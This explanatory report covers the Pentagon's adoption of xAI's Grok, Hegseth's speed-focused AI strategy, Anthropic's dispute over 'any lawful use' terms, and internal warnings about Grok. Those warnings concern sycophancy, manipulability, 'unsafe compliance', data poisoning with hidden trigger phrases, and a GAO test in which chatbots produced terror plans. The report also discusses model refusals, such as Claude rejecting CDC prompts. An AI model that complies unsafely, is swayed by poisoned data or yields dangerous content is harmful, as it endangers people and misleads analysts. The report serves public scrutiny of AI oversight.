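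Grok's faster arrival on classified systems also shows that military software does not reach every system in the same order. Breaking Defense called clearance for secret data "a much higher hurdle" than approval for GenAI.mil, yet Grok seems to have reached Maven months before it reached GenAI.mil. Vincent explains that suppliers and deployment methods differ between systems. Claude had reached classified users through Palantir, which makes Maven's software, and Grok may also have arrived through a system that the Pentagon had already approved.

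### What staff got on 31 August

The Department of War launched the product as "Starshield AI's Grok for Government". SpaceX already used the name Starshield for its government satellite services, and NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* identified SpaceX as the supplier. The launch announcement does not mention xAI, SpaceX or Musk, so a search of Pentagon announcements for "xAI" would find the December agreement but not the launch that fulfilled it.

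Users can choose Auto, Fast or Expert mode, which sets how long the model reasons before it answers. They can keep files and conversations together in lasting projects, and save instructions as "playbooks" for colleagues to reuse. The Pentagon's examples are market research for equipment buyers and supply-chain management for logistics staff. This is mostly office work, as is much of what the military does. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a person familiar with OpenAI's side as saying that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and involves a lot of documents, in areas such as personnel and contracting.

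Under the December agreement, staff would get "real-time global insights from the X platform", which the Pentagon said would give them "a decisive information advantage". Neither the launch announcement nor Lopez's account mentions live data from X. That does not prove the feature was dropped, but the Pentagon had good reason to advertise the one thing Google and OpenAI could not offer. Security might have been an obstacle, because a search on a public network can reveal what the military is interested in. But GenAI.mil already had a secure way for models to draw on web pages, according to CDO Magazine.

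The announcement does not list image generation either, and the Pentagon did not say whether it had removed that function. If the government version cannot make or edit pictures, staff cannot use it to create deepfakes as X users did in January.

### 1.7 million users of something else

At the launch, the Pentagon said that GenAI.mil had gained more than 1.7 million unique users out of a workforce of over three million. That figure does not count Grok users, because it covers the nine months before Grok opened, when the site had only Gemini. The site already had almost 1.7 million users two months earlier, according to the headline of Kelley (2026), *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. No separate count of Grok users on the site is known.

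The figure is also a poor measure of how often people use the site, because a unique user may have logged in only once. In June Michael said 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". Three weeks earlier, CDO Magazine had reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts since the December opening. That is about 44 prompts per user in just over five months. Even allowing for people who joined late, most users cannot have been using it daily.

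Officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent in September gave mixed accounts of the site. One refuses to look at the team's work until staff have run it through AI at least once. Another pays for Claude at home and said it did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That official complained that they could not build agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) or use GenAI.mil inside an email inbox. The complaint about agents is odd because the Pentagon had reported in June that it had more than 100,000, though perhaps those could not do what the official wanted. In their published comments, neither official mentioned Grok, which had been on the site for less than two weeks.

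## Why the Pentagon wanted Grok: speed, unrestricted use and the dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, three days before he promised Grok to Pentagon staff, Hegseth signed a six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). It set out how officials should choose AI models and how their own work would be judged. The memo helps to explain why the sexualised images, which Grok was still producing when Hegseth signed it, made so little difference afterwards. It cannot explain the original choice of Grok, because the Pentagon had already agreed to add it in December.

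### What the memo rewards

Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" military and set up seven flagship projects, including GenAI.mil. Another project, Agent Network, covers work from planning a campaign to carrying out a "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it.

His most concrete rule requires the CDAO to arrange deliveries so that the military can use the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. A company that can deliver in three weeks would have an advantage over one that needs three months because it tests for longer, and the memo contains no criterion that rewards longer testing.

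Thirty days is short because nobody can patch a language model like an ordinary program. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes the process for updating Claude. Anthropic trains a new model to replace the old one completely, and cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the replacement before approving it for operations. A new model can fix old faults and introduce others, so test results for the old model are only a partial guide to the new one.

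There is still a good argument for the rule. An outdated model makes mistakes that a newer one would avoid, and staff who find the official tools too weak may use unofficial ones.

The CDAO must also measure how quickly the flagship projects deploy AI and report the results every month. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. Measuring the effect on missions could in theory reveal harm, but that effect is much harder to calculate than the number of log-ins. If a manager delays a launch to investigate odd behaviour, the delay will show up in the next month's figures, but the benefit of any accident it prevents probably won't.

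Officials who want to go faster can ask a monthly Barrier Removal Board to waive any requirement that Congress has not set in law. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes security authorisations, testing and certification. Lopez reported that Hegseth described barriers of this kind as "operational risks" in his speech at SpaceX. The board comes under Michael, the chief technology officer, who also receives the monthly speed reports. His office is therefore responsible both for going faster and for deciding which checks the department can skip.

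Hegseth justified all this by arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend. Read narrowly, his statement is reasonable, because no company has a perfectly aligned model and an army that waited for one would never adopt AI. But Hegseth set no minimum standard of alignment. He also applied the same judgement to the whole department, where the consequences of an error range from a few minutes lost on a badly completed travel form to deaths from a wrongly identified target.

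Eleven days after the memo, Annett and Giordano (2026), two researchers at the Pentagon's National Defense University, warned about this kind of pressure in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. They accepted that competition with other states pushes the United States to adopt AI quickly, but argued that the hurry can reduce an institution's tolerance for "deep evaluation". They named the plan for Grok as an example of rapid adoption.

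The last two rules appear under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The CDAO had 90 days to produce benchmarks for "model objectivity", another primary criterion. The Pentagon's acquisition chief had 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services.

Under these criteria, the January images were not a reason to reject Grok. A model that digitally undresses strangers on request can still be new, popular with staff and free of restrictions on military use. A primary criterion need not be the only one, so buyers could still have rejected Grok because of the images, but on grounds that were not in the memo.

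In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight advised its contractor clients that the Pentagon might now choose suppliers partly for their willingness to support lawful military use without constraints. The firm saw a conflict with ordinary commercial safety rules and suggested that some companies might need one product for the military and another for everyone else.

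### What the Pentagon has carried out

The evidence on speed is mixed. Grok took 252 days to reach GenAI.mil after the December agreement. The 30-day rule covers new models from any supplier, not a supplier's first appearance on a particular site, so this delay does not test the rule directly. But it shows that an order from senior leadership did not remove the slow parts of the process. Now that three suppliers are on the site, the rule will be easier to check if the Pentagon publishes the dates of their model updates.

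Hegseth said in January that he had set up a "barrier removal SWAT team" with the power to waive requirements. The Pentagon has apparently not published a list of them, so it is unclear whether Grok benefited from a waiver. It also does not seem to have published the speed measures, which Hegseth wanted within 30 days of his speech.

The Pentagon still intends to test AI models. In March its Defense Innovation Unit, a Silicon Valley office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a system, called MYSTIC DEPOT, to test models against set benchmarks as soon as they are released (DefenseScoop, 2026). Fast automated tests are probably the only way to meet a 30-day deadline without skipping evaluation. The protection they give depends on the benchmarks, because a test of accuracy or coding would not reveal that a model helps people abuse one another.

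The objectivity benchmarks were due by 9 April. On 20 October the Pentagon issued guidance on the subject, but *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that it consists of contract templates and lists of documents for suppliers to provide. The guidance is also based on Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI", so the Pentagon would probably have had to issue something similar even without Hegseth's memo. The order tells agencies to buy models that are truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and have no partisan judgements deliberately built in.

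Those are reasonable things to want from a model, though they are hard to measure in military work. A model can be right or wrong about a missile's range, but a critic quoted in R Street's *Tech leader* asked what objectivity would mean when judging an adversary's intentions or which targets matter most. If suppliers mainly have to document their own neutrality, the rule may reward good documentation more than neutral models.

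The "any lawful use" term has advanced furthest, at least in individual contracts. The general clause was due by 8 July. LexBlog noted early in the year that the Pentagon had not released the wording, and the Pentagon still does not seem to have published a standard version. It had been demanding the term since autumn 2025, when it told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" as a condition for putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Hegseth's memo then applied this demand to everyone.

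The GSA considered stronger terms for civilian agencies. Its first draft clause would have required suppliers to license their AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). The draft would also have required AI systems to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes". The licence would prevent a company from forbidding a lawful use, but the output requirement applies to the model's behaviour, so a refusal by the model could put the company in breach of contract.

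The GSA's revised draft dropped the requirement about outputs, a change that the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) and three other groups welcomed in August. The final clause took effect on 19 October and deals mainly with protecting government data. It prevails over a supplier's terms of service where the two conflict, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

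### How three suppliers answered

xAI accepted the Pentagon's term for classified systems in full, as far as anyone outside can tell. Its classified contract is not public, so it may contain limits that neither side has mentioned. The company was also willing to work on weapons. In February it was competing in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, even though Musk had long opposed making "new tools for killing people", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). OpenAI was taking part as well, in a team led by another company, with its models turning spoken commands into digital instructions.

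Anthropic had the most to lose because defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and the company had a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. It had already loosened its usual rules to let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In the talks about GenAI.mil, it agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

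On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since he would be treating Claude as dangerous in one case and indispensable in the other.

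Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

OpenAI reached its own agreement on 27 February, hours after Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had kept three limits.

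| | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's use term | Accepted | Accepted, with added wording | Refused without two exceptions |
| Uses the company says it ruled out | None known | Mass domestic surveillance; directing autonomous weapons; high-stakes automated decisions | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare |
| Means of enforcing them | Not public | Its own filters, cloud-only use, cleared staff and the right to end the contract | Contract terms; it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude |
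| Result | Agreement confirmed on 23 February | Agreement on 27 February | Formal designation as a supply-chain risk on 3 March |

OpenAI's limits look similar to the ones the Pentagon had just rejected, but much of the wording ties them to existing rules. The contract bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control in some case, the ban would seem not to apply there. OpenAI says this cannot happen, because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. In the passages OpenAI has published, the contract cites the weapons directive by date, 25 January 2023, but gives no date for its general references to law and policy.

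The technical limits may be stronger. OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud and runs its own filters on them. A drone that has lost its connection cannot use a model in a data centre, whatever the contract says about autonomy. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a cloud system can still make automated decisions for weapons that stay connected.

On 2 March OpenAI added an explicit ban on deliberately tracking Americans with personal data bought from commercial sources. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use its services without a new agreement. The Pentagon was therefore willing to accept some written limits beyond a requirement that use be lawful.

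Anthropic had turned down a compromise in the last week of February. The Pentagon had offered terms that included some of Anthropic's language, a person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg, but the company thought the department could still set the restrictions aside whenever it saw a need. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken over some of Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't check his claim because the government has blacked out the oversight section of OpenAI's contract.

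### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued over the designation in two courts. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. The judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had misapplied a law meant to protect military systems from sabotage. By then government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model and that Anthropic could not access the models it had delivered, which left only the claim that the Pentagon could not trust the company.

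A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law, from 2018. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems posed a national-security risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

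The courts disagreed about how seriously to take the Pentagon's fears, but they applied different laws, so the second ruling did not cancel the first. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in late November that they probably would, because in three major cases since 2018 the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

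Neither case limits the Pentagon's freedom to buy Grok, because the legal fight was over the punishment of Anthropic. Even the Californian judge wrote that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked. Anthropic's lawyer likewise told the other court that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, officials could "just not buy it", as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) paraphrased the argument.

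The punishment still gives other suppliers a good reason to keep doubts about military uses of their models private, because they now know that refusing a contract term can lose them much more than the contract. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that companies may become more careful about publicizing disputes with the department. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reported that seventeen former officials from both parties asked the Washington court to reconsider because the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

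### Should the law or the supplier set the limits?

The Pentagon's argument is partly about democracy, since voters choose the president and Congress but not the managers of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Most people would object if a missile manufacturer decided which wars its missiles could be used in, and even Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

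A commander using three models would also have to know three sets of company rules, and might discover a conflict in the middle of an operation. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had told the Pentagon in December to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Such a call could take too long during a missile attack. Refusals had also caused trouble at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when Claude rejected some of the agency's prompts. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

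"Veto" exaggerates Anthropic's power, because its two limits were only terms in an agreement. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. If the department broke the agreement, the company could presumably complain, sue or stop supplying new models, but it could not stop an operation.

Anthropic's main reply was that the law leaves gaps. Amodei wrote to Michael that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For example, companies sell records of people's movements, purchases and browsing, and an agency may be able to buy each set legally. Until recently, the agency would have needed a large staff to make much use of them, but an AI system could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people. OpenAI evidently thought the gap was real, or at least that its critics thought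 so, since it added its ban on using bought data to track Americans three days after signing.

Under "any lawful use", the Pentagon writes some of the rules that limit it, because the main limits on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive, which the department can rewrite without asking Congress. The Barrier Removal Board can also waive requirements that are not in statutes. On a literal reading of the memo, that could include parts of this directive, though nothing suggests that the board has tried.

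Amodei also argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. This is an engineering claim, and Anthropic may well know more about it than the Pentagon does. A use can be legal even if Claude cannot do it safely.

A rule that permits every lawful use can still allow harm. Federal law on intimate images probably did not cover many of the bikini pictures from January, so such a rule would have allowed them.

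Yet company limits are a poor substitute for legislation. They apply to one product, and the customer can switch to a less scrupulous competitor. Although Anthropic refused the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term, other suppliers accepted it, and by September the department had replaced Claude in most classified work. A law against mass surveillance with AI would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. The gaps Amodei described are therefore a stronger argument for legislation than for leaving the decision to suppliers, although a supplier's refusal may be the only safeguard until Congress acts.

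### The possible reasons for choosing Grok

Grok may simply have been useful. Michael said in September that military users found it much faster than ChatGPT or Claude. Officials reportedly also rated it good at playing an adversary, which would help in war games, but there seems to be no public test of this. Before Grok was in use, the Pentagon had mainly promoted the model's access to live information from X. Speed and a distinctive data source are legitimate reasons to add a supplier, but they are weaker when the supplier's safeguards have just failed in public. The department has released no comparison showing that Grok does any military task better than its rivals.

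The Pentagon says it wanted several suppliers. Michael told reporters that depending on one model in classified systems was a mistake regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind the competition (quoted in Vincent). Good evidence supports this motive. The CDAO had signed up four companies in July 2025, before the dispute, and Hegseth called in his memo for systems in which the military can quickly replace one component with another. At Grok's launch, an official told DefenseScoop that the department wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on a supplier that is hard to leave.

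That explains why the Pentagon wanted more than one company, but not the late addition of xAI. Shutting out Anthropic also reduced competition. The department could answer that a supplier who refuses its terms isn't really available, but that would mean its demand for unrestricted use mattered more than the number of suppliers.

Politics clearly affected the treatment of Anthropic. Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth promised to switch to a "more patriotic service". The California judge concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company. Musk, by contrast, had worked in the White House, and Hegseth announced Grok's arrival at Musk's launch site and thanked him by name.

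This is much better evidence of hostility to Anthropic than of a favour to Musk, who was feuding with Trump when the Pentagon signed xAI in July 2025. Musk's competitors also got similar access to GenAI.mil: Google joined almost nine months before xAI, and ChatGPT opened on the same day as Grok. Musk's connections may still have helped xAI into the original group, but its lack of public objections to the administration's terms probably mattered more in the later decisions.

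The Pentagon also needed an alternative to Claude before it could put pressure on Anthropic. While Claude was the only model on classified systems, a threat to drop it would have hurt the military as much as the company. The timing in February fits this explanation closely. On 23 February an official confirmed xAI's agreement for classified systems. The next day Hegseth told Amodei that the department "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. Each company that agreed also made it easier to demand the same from the next, and Axios reported that officials were speeding up talks with Google and OpenAI and insisting that both accept the same term.

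The government's behaviour after the deadline also looks more like bargaining than fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using.

There is less evidence that the dispute with Anthropic led to the December agreement. The Pentagon was already arguing with Anthropic about lawful use when it signed xAI for GenAI.mil. When Hegseth announced Grok in a January speech, he also rejected models that "won't allow you to fight wars", which Quiroz-Gutierrez describes as a jab at Anthropic. But even without the dispute, Hegseth could have wanted Grok on an office website as one of several models. xAI's consent was most valuable on the classified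 systems, because the only other company there was refusing to give its own.

For this purpose, Grok only had to be good enough to make the threat believable, not as good as Claude. In February, officials still doubted they could replace Claude easily, but by 10 September, Michael said, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers.

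## The warnings about Grok inside government and what became of them

Officials at the Pentagon, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the GSA had doubts about Grok before the Pentagon allowed it onto classified systems. Most of what outsiders know about these doubts comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), published on 27 February, four days after an official confirmed xAI's agreement covering those systems. Nearly all of the newspaper's sources were anonymous, and some had probably lost an argument inside the government and hoped to reopen it. Their claims may still be right, but few public documents or named witnesses are available to check them against.

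### The early refusals

During the Biden administration, which ended in January 2025, the CDAO declined to pursue any use of Grok, according to people familiar with the matter. They said that xAI made it hard to trace Grok's training data and had done too little red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults). They also said that Grok had weak guardrails and didn't follow federal standards for responsible AI.

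Parham's account partly supports this. There were no talks with xAI before he left the CDAO, as one would expect if the office had already ruled Grok out, but this does not confirm the reasons.

In July 2025 the same office signed a contract with xAI, and it has not publicly explained what had changed. xAI had released newer models and may have addressed some of the complaints, but there was also a new administration.

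The National Security Agency conducted a classified review of several language models in November 2024. It found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, including Claude, according to people familiar with the review. They said the finding deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

The NSA's warning may be the most serious, because the agency knows a great deal about how foreign states attack computer systems and was comparing Grok with its competitors. But its concerns are secret. They could involve the model's behaviour, its training data or xAI's security, and outsiders can't tell whether the company has since fixed them.

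The review was also 15 months old when the Pentagon confirmed the classified agreement, and xAI had since replaced its main model. The review's findings were a good reason to test the new model, but neither the NSA nor the Pentagon has said publicly whether anyone repeated the review.

### The GSA sold Grok but kept it off its own test site

The GSA reversed its position on Grok more than once. After the chatbot's antisemitic posts in July 2025, the agency quietly removed it from a list of approved suppliers. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs the GSA's purchasing arm, then emailed staff that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH", according to Landymore's Futurism summary of a Wired report. The schedule is the GSA's catalogue of products that agencies can buy on terms it has already negotiated, and "WH" is the White House.

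In September the GSA agreed with xAI to offer agencies Grok 4 for 42 cents until March 2027. An official said the agency's AI safety team had tested the model for systemic biases and judged it safe, according to FedScoop's *GSA nominee open to reviewing Grok AI selection process* (2025).

Yet the GSA did not add Grok to USAi, a site where federal staff can try out models from several companies. Briefly's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok* gave continuing internal safety tests as the reason. The GSA was therefore selling other agencies a model that it had not cleared for its own test site. It could argue in its defense that each agency has to assess the risks of what it buys, and that the first round of tests covered only bias. Those tests could not show whether the model would explain how to do something dangerous.

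Edward Forst, Trump's nominee to lead the GSA, faced questions about Grok at his Senate hearing on 23 October. Gary Peters, a Democrat, wanted him to pause its use until the committee had seen the procurement documents. Forst refused, but he promised to find out how the agency had chosen Grok and to "rectify" any gaps in the process.

Forst seems to have taken the question seriously once he had the job. The New Republic's *Trump Team Finally Realizes Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Is a Disaster*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that his warning about Grok's safety reached the White House. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, eventually called a senior xAI executive. No public account describes what she asked for or what the company did in response. The New Republic's headline overstates what happened, because the administration did not stop the Pentagon's deal or take Grok off sale.

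A GSA team that studies AI had also circulated a report to the agency's leaders. It concluded that Grok's safety failures went beyond unusual cases and "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Wilkins's *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed* adds that the GSA considered Grok too eager to please its users and too easy to manipulate.

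"Unguarded configurations" probably means the model without the extra instructions and filters that an organisation can add. A public chatbot usually has hidden instructions about what to refuse, but an agency that connects its own software directly to the model may have to write these itself. An outside security company reached a similar conclusion about Grok 4, calling it "not suitable for enterprises" without substantial security instructions, according to CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake*.

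This leaves open whether a well-configured Grok is safe enough. The Pentagon has many engineers and says GenAI.mil has guardrails, but a small agency that bought Grok for 42 cents may have nobody who can write good instructions or test whether they work.

At the end of February, Grok was still missing from USAi, largely because of the safety concerns. xAI's logo appeared on the site because GSA officials had been told to put it there, but visitors could choose only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reported that the GSA began charging agencies for USAi around the start of September. It is unclear whether Grok has been added since.

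Gruenbaum, who had relayed the White House's instruction to put Grok back, responded for the GSA. He said the agency rigorously evaluates all frontier models, had "followed established procedures" with Grok and was determined to "keep it on schedule", presumably meaning in the catalogue. He did not dispute the team's findings.

### Data poisoning

People who had reviewed Grok for the government told The Wall Street Journal that recent tests showed it was more susceptible than other models to "data poisoning", in which false or manipulated material corrupts the data a model relies on.

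AI companies train their models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. An attacker can publish material that a company is likely to collect, without breaking into its computers. If enough of this material gets past the company's filters, the model may learn a falsehood as fact. It may also learn to behave differently when a certain phrase appears, which testers are unlikely to discover unless they happen to use that phrase.

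xAI has an unusual exposure to this because it trains Grok partly on posts from X, where anybody can publish in bulk. Musk even asked users for training material that was "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", according to Hansen, a reporter for MeriTalk. That was an open invitation to supply contentious claims, and a foreign intelligence service could accept it as easily as anyone else.

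Suppose another country spreads an invented story that one of its generals is about to defect. An American analyst asks Grok about the general and gets the story without its source. If the analyst asks again in different words, Grok may repeat the story, and the second answer can look like confirmation. Intelligence analysts look for independent sources for a claim, and a poisoned model can make one planted story look like several independent reports.

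A closed network stops secrets from getting out, but it does not solve this problem, because the model may have learned the false story before anyone installed it. The CDAO's complaint about untraceable training data therefore mattered for security, since an agency that doesn't know where the data came from has little chance of finding what an enemy put there.

The claim that Grok is worse than its rivals is hard to assess because the newspaper gives neither figures nor a description of the tests. Government reviewers usually can't retrain a company's model to see how bad training data affects it. They may instead have tested how easily false statements in documents given to Grok affect its answers. This is a different weakness, but it matters just as much to an agency that wants to use a model to analyze intercepted messages or live posts from X.

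### Matthew Johnson's memos and departure

Matthew Johnson was the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI. His division issued the department's policy on generative AI and led its red teaming of the most advanced models, according to the Cryptologic Foundation's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*. That made it the Pentagon office most likely to be responsible for finding faults in Grok.

His team circulated memos that described Grok's safety problems and questioned whether the model met the government's ethical standards. The memos went up the chain of command. Johnson stepped down in mid-February, roughly ten days before the official confirmed the agreement for classified systems.

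People familiar with the matter said Johnson left partly because safety had become "an afterthought" in the push to expand AI. He did not confirm this. When the newspaper asked, he pointed to a LinkedIn post saying he was proud of his team, which had been "continually faced with impossible situations". The post suggests frustration, but he did not say what made the situations impossible.

*Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) later said that Johnson's warnings had reportedly received "little to no attention". The claim is plausible, but the document adds no evidence of its own, and the Pentagon has not described how his superiors responded.

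Grok may not have been the main reason Johnson left. A month earlier, Hegseth had issued his strategy for adopting AI faster, and Defense One (2026) listed "responsible AI", a phrase in Johnson's job title, among the "blockers" the strategy aimed to remove. That alone could have given him good reason to leave.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, replied that the department was "excited" to work with xAI, which he called one of America's "national champion" AI companies. He expected to put Grok on GenAI.mil "in the very near future", though that took six more months. He did not address the NSA's findings or Johnson's memos. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper.

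### Letters from Congress

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth on 10 September 2025, two months after the Pentagon signed its contract with xAI. She asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, what xAI would do, and who would be accountable if Grok caused an operational or security failure. She wanted an answer within two weeks.

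On 9 February 2026 six more Democrats wrote to him, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026). They asked whether the Pentagon had looked into Grok's fake pornography and antisemitic posts before Hegseth announced its adoption, and whether it had compared Grok with other models. They also asked whether SpaceX, which had bought xAI a week earlier and was already a defence contractor, would be able to see what military staff typed. They requested answers by 2 March.

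Warren (2026) wrote again on 15 March with ten questions to be answered by the end of the month. She requested the classified agreement and asked whether the Pentagon had required xAI to address the problems raised by the NSA, the GSA and Johnson. Her last question was whether Grok had gone through any "Test and Evaluation (T&E) Process", which she described as typical of every other Pentagon acquisition. In such a process, the military checks that a system works for its intended users and tasks before relying on it.

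This is probably the most useful question in any of the letters, because the Pentagon could answer it without revealing secrets. It could say yes, name the office responsible and give the date. Warren took her account of the internal reviews from The Wall Street Journal, so her letter is not additional evidence that the warnings were accurate.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon answered any of the three letters. In her March letter, Warren again raised doubts about how xAI had won its contract, which suggests that she had not received a satisfactory answer to her first. Senate Democrats were in the minority, so they could not issue subpoenas on their own.

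Warren also asked whether Grok would be part of critical operational systems. The closest thing to a public answer was Stanley's sworn statement to a court in June about Grok's use against Iran.

No inspector general is known to have reviewed Grok, but the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested Grok, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini later in 2026. All four produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). This is evidence of weak safeguards across the industry, but it doesn't show how the Pentagon chose or tested Grok.

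### Public Citizen's appeals under the government's own rules

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, urged the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how federal agencies buy and use AI, to block federal adoption of Grok. About 30 other organisations supported its first letter, in August 2025. Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok* cites an OMB memo that requires agencies to stop using an AI system if they cannot adequately reduce its risks. A second memo extends the requirements to systems that agencies buy.

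The coalition also cited the truthfulness and neutrality rules in Trump's order against "woke AI". Grok had promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and expressed scepticism about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The order's wording applies well to Grok's record, though the administration presumably did not write it with Musk's chatbot in mind.

Weeks after this letter, the GSA signed its 42-cent deal. The coalition wrote again in October, according to FedScoop's *The fight over Grok in government rages on*. This time it said that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had confirmed that the order was meant to prevent exactly this kind of behaviour. A third letter followed in February 2026, after the image scandal. Grok stayed on sale, and it is unclear whether OMB replied to any of the letters.

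*The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) gives the best example of a possible breach. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, was trying out Grok to answer questions, summarise material and draft documents. Energy Department records listed both the pre-deployment testing and the impact assessment as "in-progress". Branch, who works for Public Citizen, concludes that the laboratory was using Grok before the safety review was finished. The laboratory could reply that a pilot is a way of testing a product, which is a fair point if staff were only experimenting.

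The OMB rules provide a weaker argument against Grok at the Pentagon. They impose the strictest duties on "high-impact" uses of AI but exempt national security systems, which include the classified networks. Public Citizen's legal case therefore applied least to the most sensitive uses of Grok.

Civilian agencies made little use of Grok. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) examined federal records for 2025 that listed more than 400 uses of AI with a named supplier. Three involved Grok or xAI, while 234 involved technology based on OpenAI's models, 33 involved Google and 26 involved Anthropic. In April xAI lost a bid to build a Grok product for the Department of Veterans Affairs because the chatbot had not met the department's requirements, according to one person familiar with the matter.

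The warnings do not account for all of this. Agencies could not buy Grok under the GSA deal until September 2025, so it had little time to appear in that year's records. Some staff also preferred other models. A Pentagon source told Reuters that people at DARPA, the department's research agency, generally didn't use Grok and that it was "just not the best model out there".

### Did the image scandal matter for military use?

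Branch thinks it did, and called for the government to suspend Grok pending a full safety review. The obvious objection is that the Pentagon could hardly repeat what happened in January, which required an image editor, photographs of strangers and a public network. An officer who asks Grok to summarize supply reports on a closed network is doing something entirely different, and is much easier to identify and discipline than an anonymous user of X.

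Military users also need a model to do some things that a consumer chatbot should refuse, such as helping to plan an air strike. A system that refuses to do this for a targeting officer is useless. Some of what the GSA's reviewers called unsafe compliance might therefore appeal to the Pentagon.

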